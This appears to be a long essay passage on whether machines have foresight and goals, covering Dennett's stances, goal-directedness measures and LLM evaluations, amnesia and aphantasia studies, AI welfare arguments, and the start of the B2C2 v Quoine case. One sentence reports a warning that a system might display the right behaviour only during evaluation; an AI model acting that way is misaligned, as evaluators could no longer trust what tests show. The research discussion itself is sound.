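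A language model might write that it is adding a branch now and will correct its length later. Researchers could change that sentence and see whether the next design changed with it. If the design stayed the same, the sentence probably didn't guide it.

We can't copy activity from one engineer's brain to another's, but we can run a simpler version of the test. Suppose an engineer leaves an awkward gap in a housing and says it is for a filter she has not designed yet. If we tell her that the device will no longer need a filter and she closes the gap, that is good evidence that she left it there because of the filter.

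## Is foresight in the machine or in the observer's description?

People usually ascribe foresight to something without looking inside it. A chess player who has never seen her computer opponent's code may say that it is preparing an attack when it moves a rook to an open file. Her statement may be a fact about the computer or only a convenient way to describe it.

### Three ways to predict a move

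In 1971 Dennett used a chess computer to introduce three "stances", or ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, the computer's opponent would calculate its move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which would take far longer than the game. From the design stance, she assumes that the computer will work as its makers intended. If she knows that they gave it a list of standard openings, she can predict its first few moves without any physics, unless it has a fault. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so she expects it to make the best move available. She doesn't need to know anything about the program, but her prediction will fail if the computer plays badly.

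Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it doesn't always help. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

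Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance is useful for predicting much of what it does. This seems to make whether it has a goal depend on the observer. A being that could predict our behavior from physics quickly enough would not need the intentional stance, and it would be strange if we had no goals from its point of view.

Dennett replied in *True Believers* (1981) with a story about a Martian who can predict events from physics. The Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human managed without one. Dennett concludes that the human has noticed a real pattern that the Martian has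 missed. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success is an objective fact.

This is a good answer for goals, but it is not enough for foresight. McCarthy compares two noughts and crosses programs, only one of which looks ahead. The intentional stance predicts both equally well in ordinary games.

### Why List and McCarthy disagree about chess

List accepts much of Dennett's method but thinks his definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. For List, a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that something is an agent, especially if we can't adequately explain it any other way, but the explanation doesn't make it an agent. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would exist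 without their explanations.

Explanations of this kind are useful partly because people often ask why one thing happened rather than another. If a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they want to know why it drove on instead. Saying that it took the cyclist for a shadow answers that question in a way that a list of its electrical states does not.

List applies his test to a chess computer that considers every legal move and makes the one its objective function scores highest. He points out that one can describe the computer as choosing its moves, or as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The second description explains the computer's behaviour about as well without mentioning an agent. He concludes that calling the computer a choice-making agent would credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has, and he says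 the same of a thermostat.

McCarthy reached the opposite conclusion because, on his theory, a program that compares the results of its possible moves is choosing. He would see no need to ask whether another description is just as good.

List acknowledges that the second description may not eliminate the choice if the rule that takes each position to the next has to mention the objective function. "Go to the position with the highest score four moves from now" leaves out the word "choose", but the computer still has to compare positions to follow it. A complete table of positions and replies would avoid the comparison, but chess has far too many positions to write out.

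The two verdicts are also about slightly different things. List is asking whether the computer has free will, so he has reason to set a high standard. Foresight requires less, so a chess program that looks ahead can have it even if List is right that it isn't a choice-making agent. The same is true of the ST5 program. Its engineers could explain the whole run as copying and altering lists of commands, without calling the program an agent, but they would still have to mention the simulator's forecasts to explain why it kept the lists it did.

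List adds that a system may count as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are not feasible in practice. This makes agency depend partly on the observer, since an explanation may be feasible for the programmer but not for her customer. List can reply that the two have different evidence about the same fact. Complexity isn't enough by itself, though. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a storm, but treating the storm as an agent doesn't help anyone predict it.

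### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a thing's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it receives to what it does. An "agent" does what best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If each hypothesis is equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

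Suppose a toy car passes six junctions and each time takes the turning that leads to its charger. An agent that wants to reach the charger and takes the right turning 90% of the time would do this with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A device that turns left or right at random would do it with probability 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that the car is an agent is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.016), or about 97%.

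Now suppose the observer notices that the turns were left, right, left, right, left, right. A device that starts in either direction and then alternates 99% of the time would produce them with probability 0.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.48. If this is the device hypothesis, the probability that the car is an agent falls to about 53%. It falls only because the observer has thought of another mechanism, since the car's turns are the same as before.

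Orseau and colleagues reduced this problem by considering many mechanisms together. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The table shows how surprising the path was under each hypothesis, measured by the negative logarithm of the path's probability. A lower number means the hypothesis predicted the path better.

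| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the direct path to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the path is about 940 (e^6.85) times as likely under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis.

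In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30 and the device hypothesis 64.49, where a lower score is better. When they did not, the agent hypothesis scored 92.14, so the device hypothesis was preferred. Similarly, a person who sets off for the post office, remembers that it is closed and goes to the bakery would look like a device to an observer who assumed that people never change their minds.

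The method does not show whether an agent looks ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching through future positions. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than its list of weights, which is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it. The same probably applies to the engineer's one-pass network, because "it produces antennas that meet the specification" is a short description that predicts its output well, even if the network makes no forecast when it runs.

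### How strongly does behaviour point to a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but replace the two categories with a scale. They ask how much better one can predict a thing's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The assumption covers agents of any level of skill, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero. For a single decision, the score is the average of:

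ln(probability of the action, assuming the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of the first term is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and the second term is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse approaches the cheese or avoids it.

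The difficulty of the goal also matters. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a world with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course, and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score of a perfect agent fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Similarly, a program that meets a very demanding antenna specification gives more evidence of a goal than one whose specification nearly any bent wire would satisfy.

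The score depends heavily on which results the observer chooses to measure. If the results include the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum, because the hypothesis "its goal is to do exactly this" predicts it perfectly. A music box, for example, would count as perfectly directed at playing its tune. If the observer leaves out what a system is pursuing, the score may be much too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for goals that certain variables provide, and say that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

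They also prove a result that limits what the score can show about foresight. If a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the decision must appear at least as directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. Suppose a commuter's choice of bus affects whether she gets to a meeting only by affecting whether she catches a train. Her choice will then appear at least as directed at the train as at the meeting, so an observer can't conclude from the score alone that she had the meeting in mind.

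*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition that relies less on the observer's choice of goal: something is an agent if it would change its policy when it became aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires the greenhouse so that the heater's switch turns on a cooler. A gardener who found this out would stop pressing the switch on cold nights, but the greenhouse program as described would keep turning it on because it has no way to learn what the switch does. A forecast still guides the program's action, so a machine can have foresight without being an agent under this definition.

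### Unable or unwilling?

A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't, or because it isn't really pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

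In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and a separate test of how accurately it measures a single block shows that it could have averaged 17 cm. Its score is then the 1.5 cm it gained over random pairs divided by the 2 cm it could have gained, or 0.75. A model with perfect measuring skills might have averaged 18 cm, but the score is based on what this model could have achieved with the skills it has.

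The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

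The distinction applies to people too. A surveyor who can measure a wall to the millimetre may do it carelessly when it is one of forty jobs that day. But a low score could also mean that a system combines its skills poorly, and the formula would score this as a lack of goal-directedness unless the researchers had tested the ability to combine skills separately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for combining behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity, partly because ability can be confused with purpose.

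### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

So far the observer has inferred a goal from behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the goals are known and use an agent's behaviour to infer what it knows. They prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of how the agent works internally.

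It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can always observe the current state and has at least two possible actions. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

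The proof gives the agent goals that it can reach in either of two ways and observes which way it chooses. Suppose a door opens on 60% of pushes. An experimenter tells a robot that it can succeed either by the door opening more than k times in ten pushes or by it opening at most k times. The robot's first move must show which result it is trying for. A competent robot will try for "more than k" when k is 2 and for "at most k" when k is 9. As k increases, it should switch at around 6, so the experimenter can estimate how often the door opens from the robot's first moves alone. Repeating this for other actions and states gives a model of the whole environment.

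If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent, then:

| P̂ − P | ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.0105 if it can handle 5,001. So an agent that succeeds at longer tasks must have a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception, since an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities, even if it is perfect.

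*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion without requiring the agent to see everything.

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a model in the sense that its responses to all possible goals fix the model, so an outsider could work it out from them. This would be true even of an agent that consisted of a gigantic table with an action for every goal and every history. Information about the door would be spread over many of the table's entries, but the table would never compute what the door was going to do. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that capable machines must have foresight, because an agent could contain a model in this sense without using it to represent a future before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that "world model" remains a surprisingly ambiguous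 term, partly because one can view any policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

The theorem also doesn't apply to most design programs. The ST5 program had one goal at a time and could not have found an engineer or opened a door. The result is more relevant to a language model that can design many kinds of device and carry out long tasks, though the real world doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly.

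### The objection from granularity

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin by removing the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every path is then equally good for finding it, and a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. Both score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The woman who searched her flat for keys that were in the river would have the same problem if the observer measured only whether she got them.

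A deeper problem is how precisely to state the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each of these goals fits its behaviour in the maze. Adding a second mouse makes the behaviour harder to interpret, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it.

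They don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because the same goal can take different forms in different systems, and part of it may lie outside the system. A mouse, for example, may look for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells kept track of progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without explicitly representing the goal.

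The failed probe is weak evidence against the results of the chess and Sokoban experiments, because comparing the raw weights of many separately trained networks is a different and probably harder task than reading one network's activity while it works on a problem.

Granularity is a difficulty in describing people's goals as well as machines'. A man who puts the kettle on may want tea, a hot drink, or an excuse to leave his desk, and he may not know which. We can find out more by telling him that there is no tea left and seeing whether he makes coffee. Experimenters can likewise replace the cheese with another yellow object. Such tests may never reduce the possibilities to one, but they can rule many out, and what they rule out doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and their argument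 supports this modest view better than it supports the title of their paper.

### Foresight as one score in five

Regulators may want a number even if philosophers don't agree on what it measures. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a scale of "functional intentionality", by which they mean a pattern of behaviour and not consciousness. Evaluators would give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five features: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). Volition means acting on its own initiative, and temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time. The overall score is the average:

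score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

| Foresight score | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reacts without anticipating anything |
| 1 | Predicts only trivial consequences |
| 2 | Identifies the direct results of its actions |
| 3 | Anticipates delayed or indirect consequences |
| 4 | Reliably forecasts several alternative courses of events |

A total below 1 puts a system at level 0, and a total of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Systems at higher levels need more human supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari also think developers can deliberately lower a system's score, for instance by limiting how far ahead it plans.

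The average score is not a measure of foresight. A system with 4 for foresight and 1 for everything else averages 1.6, while a system with no foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2. The second would get much stricter supervision, which may be sensible if the aim is to control persistent, independent systems. The separate foresight score is more informative, but it is based only on behaviour, so a system that had memorised its answers could score as well as one that worked them out.

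Chiappetta and Mahari call the scale a proposal and not a validated benchmark. Their only worked example is a hypothetical program that drafts contracts, which they place at about 3.0. They also warn that a system might display the right behaviour only during the evaluation. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of "agency" and an "intention quotient" to help decide after an accident whether an autonomous system acted intentionally.

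### What people say about machines

People readily ascribe goals to things. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one person described it in mostly geometrical terms. The others talked about characters who chased, hid or fought. Nobody thinks the shapes foresaw anything, so a strong tendency to describe something as if it had goals isn't enough to show that it has a mind.

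People are more reserved about attributing mental states to a machine when they can choose a mechanical explanation instead. Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed 106 participants sets of photographs of a humanoid robot and asked them to move a slider between two explanations of what it was doing. One explanation referred to mental states such as wanting or thinking, and the other to mechanisms such as sensors and programming. The average was 40.7 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). This modest lean towards the mechanical means that people often gave the mental explanation at least some weight.

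To find out whether the robot's nature makes the difference, researchers have to describe a person and a machine doing the same thing. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave 90 participants pictures and descriptions of eight actions, performed by either a human or a humanoid robot. Participants judged the human's and the robot's actions to be similarly intentional, but their ratings of how plausible goals were as explanations differed somewhat between the two.

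Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute knowledge of a risk, which is closer to foresight. Their 513 participants read about a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed mental states such as knowledge to all three to a similar degree. The researchers also let them say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but they mostly did not.

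These results are evidence about the ordinary concept of knowledge. If competent speakers say that a robot knew of a danger, and still say so when offered a weaker phrase, the meaning of "know" probably doesn't restrict it to living things. But the participants only read a story that told them what the robot was and what it did, and a story can include a robot that knows things whether or not a real robot could. People can also agree on how to apply a word and be wrong, as they were when they called whales fish.

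People do not ascribe every mental capacity to machines so readily. List cites work by Astobiza (2024) on whether the public believes that machines have free will, and reads it as suggesting that people generally do not. Someone can consistently think that a robot knew what would happen but was not free to do anything else.

In another experiment, with 347 participants, Kneer and Stuart (2021) varied the abilities of an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were more willing to say that the system knew of the risk when they thought it had greater cognitive abilities. So even people who had only a story to go on took the system's knowledge to depend on its abilities, which they could be wrong about, rather than on how they chose to describe it.

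## Does envisaging a goal require consciousness?

Marx said that the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the structure in his imagination first. This could mean that he has a description of the building that guides his work, or that he experiences something like seeing it. A man packing for a week in Spain can envisage the trip in either way. He may picture himself on a hot beach or just know that it will be hot, and he packs sun cream in both cases.

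If envisaging an outcome only means having a usable representation of it, the greenhouse program may envisage a cold night when it computes a temperature of 3 °C. If it means experiencing an imagined scene, a machine that isn't conscious can't envisage anything.

### Mental time travel

Tulving, who proposed the spoon test, distinguished knowing from remembering. A woman may know that she had a party on her seventh birthday because her mother told her about it, but she remembers the party only if she can relive some of it. *The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale* describes two kinds of awareness that Tulving thought characteristic of remembering: autonoesis, the awareness that a memory is one's own, and chronesthesia, the awareness of time passing and of one's own place in it.

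The same kinds of awareness let people imagine themselves in the future. Psychologists call the ability to relive the past and imagine the future "mental time travel". *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* treats the conscious experience of reliving an event as the defining feature of mental time travel into the past. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* quotes Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who wrote that mental time travel "lies at the heart of human consciousness".

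This view fits many ordinary cases. The girl in Tulving's story takes a spoon to bed because she imagines going without pudding at another party and dislikes the thought. Someone could argue that a mere description of the party would not have led her to take the spoon.

If mental time travel is conscious by definition, an unconscious machine can't do it. But the machine might still have another kind of foresight, as people do when they renew a passport before it expires without imagining themselves at the airport. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* proposes widening the term "mental time travel" to include representations that don't involve reliving or pre-living an event.

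### Designers without a mind's eye

People with aphantasia report that they can't form mental images at will. The Conversation's *The art of aphantasia* estimates that they make up 2–5% of the population, and mentions artists, designers and architects among them. Glen Keane, the animator who designed Ariel in Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, has aphantasia, and his mind was blank when he sat down to design her.

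Keane evidently didn't need to picture Ariel to design her, but he may not have foreseen her in any other way either. According to The Conversation, he had no preconception of what he would draw. An artist can draw a line, look at it and change it, so the drawing can partly replace a mental image.

Product designers also vary in their mental imagery. In Hart and Hay's *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a preliminary study of 16 designers, most said they always or sometimes used imagery when thinking of ideas, but one had difficulty forming images at all.

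A planning task done without pencil and paper is better evidence. In the One Touch Stockings of Cambridge, a relative of the Tower of London, people see two arrangements of coloured balls and work out how many moves would turn one into the other, without moving any balls. Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022) gave this and other tasks to 20 people with congenital aphantasia and 20 with typical imagery, matched for age and IQ. On a questionnaire about the vividness of their imagery, which runs from 16 to 80, the people with aphantasia scored below 25 and the others above 35. When the problems required more imagined moves, the groups differed in speed but not in accuracy.

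*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports a similar pattern for mental rotation, in which people judge how an object would look if it were turned. Participants with aphantasia were at least as accurate as others, though often slower. One person described using a sense of space and movement instead of a picture.

In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia reported being almost completely unable to imagine future events in any sensory detail. So a person may be able to plan several moves ahead without being able to picture next summer's holiday.

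People with aphantasia may form images without having conscious access to them, a possibility that *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses. In an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo, participants made judgements such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as the others, but slower on everything except spatial layouts. If they were using images they did not experience, this would be a good example of a usable representation without a conscious scene. But they may instead have used words or a sense of space, which could have been conscious. Someone planning moves might silently say "blue to the left, then red on top", for example. Aphantasia therefore gives us reason to doubt that planning needs visual experience, but not that it needs any experience at all.

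### A man who could not imagine tomorrow

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, K.C. could no longer remember any event from his life. He still knew facts about himself, such as which school he had attended. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his mind as "blank", and compared it to being in an empty room and being told to find a chair.

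Some researchers concluded from this conversation that K.C. was trapped in the present. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, disagreed. K.C. could explain that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet, and that he could change it by acting differently. Craver and colleagues think the phrase "temporal consciousness" has misled people. Researchers first use it to mean remembering and imagining personal events, then extend it to every way of dealing with time, so someone who lacks the first ability seems to lack the rest.

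They also wanted to know whether the future mattered to K.C. when he made decisions. Most people value a reward less if they have to wait for it, which psychologists call temporal discounting. A common formula is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), V is the present value of an amount A after a delay D, and k is larger for less patient people. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 100), or $50 today. A person for whom only the present existed would have a very large k, while a person who ignored time would have a k of 0 and would wait ten years for one extra dollar.

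K.C. did neither of these things. *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that he discounted future rewards systematically and within the range of healthy people. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) compares K.C. and five other amnesic patients with 20 healthy people. Participants chose between a smaller amount immediately and either $100 or $2,000 after one of seven delays, from a week to ten years. A computer adjusted the immediate amount after each choice until it was close to what the delayed amount was worth to the person. K.C. was at the 50th percentile for $100 and the 63rd for $2,000, where a higher percentile means more patience. The other five patients were also in the normal range.

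When Kwan asked the patients how they had decided, K.C. and several others mentioned a "gut feeling". K.C. could not imagine spending the money and said he supposed he would put it in the bank.

This is good evidence that a person can give weight to the future without imagining himself in it. It is weaker evidence about envisaging a goal, because the experimenter described both outcomes and K.C. only had to choose. Kwan also considers whether the patients followed a fixed rule, such as turning down every offer below a certain amount. To test their flexibility, she had them think about events in their own future, such as an appointment or an outing, before making similar choices. This makes healthy people more willing to wait, and it had the same effect on most of the patients. Kwan, Craver and colleagues therefore conclude in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal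 choice* that amnesia need not prevent the effect. However, another group of amnesic patients did not show the effect.

The money was also imaginary. *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting* (Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2023) compared choices of this kind with choices whose results people experienced immediately. Seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people could straight away see a photograph partly covered by thick lines, or wait up to 25 seconds for the whole photograph. The patients chose normally with imaginary money, but with the photographs they tended to keep choosing to wait even as the wait got longer.

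The second result doesn't show that the patients needed conscious imagination to choose normally, because the hippocampus, which was damaged in these patients, may also be needed to combine the experience of a delay with that of a reward. The normal result with money is not conclusive either, since Patt and colleagues estimated that a study of this size could reliably detect only large differences.

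There is also some doubt about what amnesic patients can imagine. Another patient, H.C., had done badly on an earlier test of imagining the future. When Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011) tested her again, she did as well as healthy people (*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*). They suggest that details of the earlier test had made her ability look worse than it was.

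K.C. was awake, understood the questions and was conscious of the offers on the screen. The people with aphantasia were all conscious too. No experiment of this kind can show that a system with no experience at all could envisage a goal, because everyone who takes part is conscious.

### Can an unconscious state be about anything?

Whether a machine without experience could envisage anything is partly a philosophical question. List's conditions for free will, which include intentional agency, do not mention consciousness. In an earlier article, *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), he argues that a company can be an agent without having experiences of its own. For example, a bakery chain may open a shop in Leeds to win customers there. Its directors are conscious, but on his view the chain itself has no experiences.

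Searle, who thought that computers have only borrowed meaning, argues in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. His reason is that we always think of things in some particular way. A woman who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O. She would drink from the same glass in either case, so her behaviour doesn't determine which she wants. Searle thinks that facts about her neurons don't determine it either, and that only her conscious point of view can.

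Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) make the related claim that a basic kind of intentionality comes from experience itself. If they are right, a thought is about a bridge partly because of what it is like to have that thought.

One could reply that the difference between representing something as water and representing it as H₂O can affect what a system does. A program might store "water" and "H₂O" as separate names and use only one of them when it answers a question about chemistry. But this reply works only if a state's role inside a system can give it meaning, which Searle denies.

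Blindsight seems to be a counterexample. A patient known as T.N. was blind because strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He still walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything, though he was not aware of seeing the obstacles. Something in him apparently represented them. But Searle could reply either that this state was of a kind that could have been conscious, or that it was brain activity with no mental content.

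Searle's view does not require a conscious image at the moment of action. The man with the umbrella can pick it up while thinking about his work, because he could become conscious of his belief about the rain. For Searle, a program that could never have conscious states would not have foresight in the full sense. Its figure of 3 °C turns on the heater, but it would be about the temperature only to the people who use the program. This position is consistent, but it depends on his theory of meaning, and the experiments on imagery and memory don't support it.

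### Planning as evidence of consciousness

Planning could be evidence of consciousness even if unconscious things can also plan. In the same way, a wet street is evidence of rain even though a street cleaner can also make a street wet.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to combine evidence of this kind. The model includes 13 "stances", which are theories or informal views about what consciousness depends on. Each stance gives weight to some of 20 general features, such as intelligence or biological similarity. Experts estimate whether a system has each of 206 more specific properties, called indicators, and the model uses these estimates to update the probability that the system is conscious under each stance. It then averages the results, giving more weight to stances that experts find more plausible.

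In a simplified version with planning as the only indicator, suppose the starting probability that a program is conscious is 10%. One stance expects 90% of conscious systems to be able to plan, but only 45% of unconscious ones. If the program can plan:

P(conscious | plans) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.18

Under another stance, 85% of unconscious systems would also plan, so the probability rises only to about 10.5%. Under a stance on which planning is irrelevant, it stays at 10%.

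So planning is weaker evidence of consciousness the more easily an unconscious system could do it. A programmer can write the two-step antenna planner in a few lines, and hardly anyone would think that program is conscious. Planning that nobody programmed, like the Sokoban network's, might be stronger evidence, but only on a stance that connects such abilities with consciousness.

Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence in their model weighed against language models from 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. It weighed much more heavily against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. Chickens are surely worse than language models at planning events, so other properties must matter a great deal in the model. The researchers advise particular caution about the model's probabilities. *The Economist* has since used the model with newer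 data.

### Agency without proof of experience

Some philosophers think a machine's interests could matter morally even if we never find out whether it is conscious. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe two possible routes to moral status, consciousness and "robust agency", which is the ability to set and pursue goals through one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. They suggest that certain kinds of planning and reasoning might be enough for robust agency, and that AI systems might soon have them.

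They claim only that there is a realistic chance that agency is enough for moral status, but they argue that this chance gives AI companies a reason to assess their systems and prepare policies. Similarly, a demolition crew should search a building if there is a one in ten chance that somebody is inside. The comparison is imperfect because the crew can find out whether anybody is there, while nobody knows how to find out whether agency matters without experience.

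Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini make a bolder argument in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. In one simulated town, such an agent planned a Valentine's Day party and invited other agents to it. Their argument is roughly:

1. Some language agents have beliefs and desires.
2. On several leading theories, a life can go better for someone because their desires come true, or because they gain things such as knowledge or achievement.
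3. Therefore some language agents may have lives that can go better or worse for them, even if they have no experiences.

Searle would reject the first step. A more common objection concerns the second. If the party is cancelled and the agent feels no disappointment, it is hard to see how the cancellation was bad for it. Supporters can reply that things we never experience may also be bad for us, as when a man's friends despise him but hide it perfectly. Their opponents can answer that the man is still conscious, and that we may care about the deception only because he is.

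The argument may also apply too widely. If having goals and plans is enough for welfare, the bakery chain might have a welfare separate from that of its staff and customers, yet few people would feel sorry for it if it failed to open in Leeds. Another difficulty is that someone can edit the agent's written record. If replacing "hold a party" with "stay at home" turns a failure into a success, we may doubt that the agent's welfare was ever at stake. A defender could reply that changing a person's desires by brain surgery would raise the same problem.

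Foresight alone would not satisfy either account. Sion says that representing future outcomes may contribute to intentional agency but doesn't establish the goals, beliefs and desires that people usually associate with agency. The ST5 program computed how thousands of unbuilt antennas would perform, but could not set or reconsider its own goals. On these accounts, an engineer who stopped it halfway through a run would have no reason to think she had harmed it.

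## How do courts and patent offices decide whose foresight counts?

Judges sometimes have to decide what someone knew about an event when only computers were active. Judges in Singapore had to do this after two companies' programs traded with each other at an extraordinary price without the knowledge of the people responsible for them. Patent officials have a similar problem when a program designs a device and the law requires a human inventor.

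### Ether at 250 times the usual price

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. Simon Thorley, the trial judge in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019), describes how Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing Quoine's orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Its warning messages were off, so nobody noticed.

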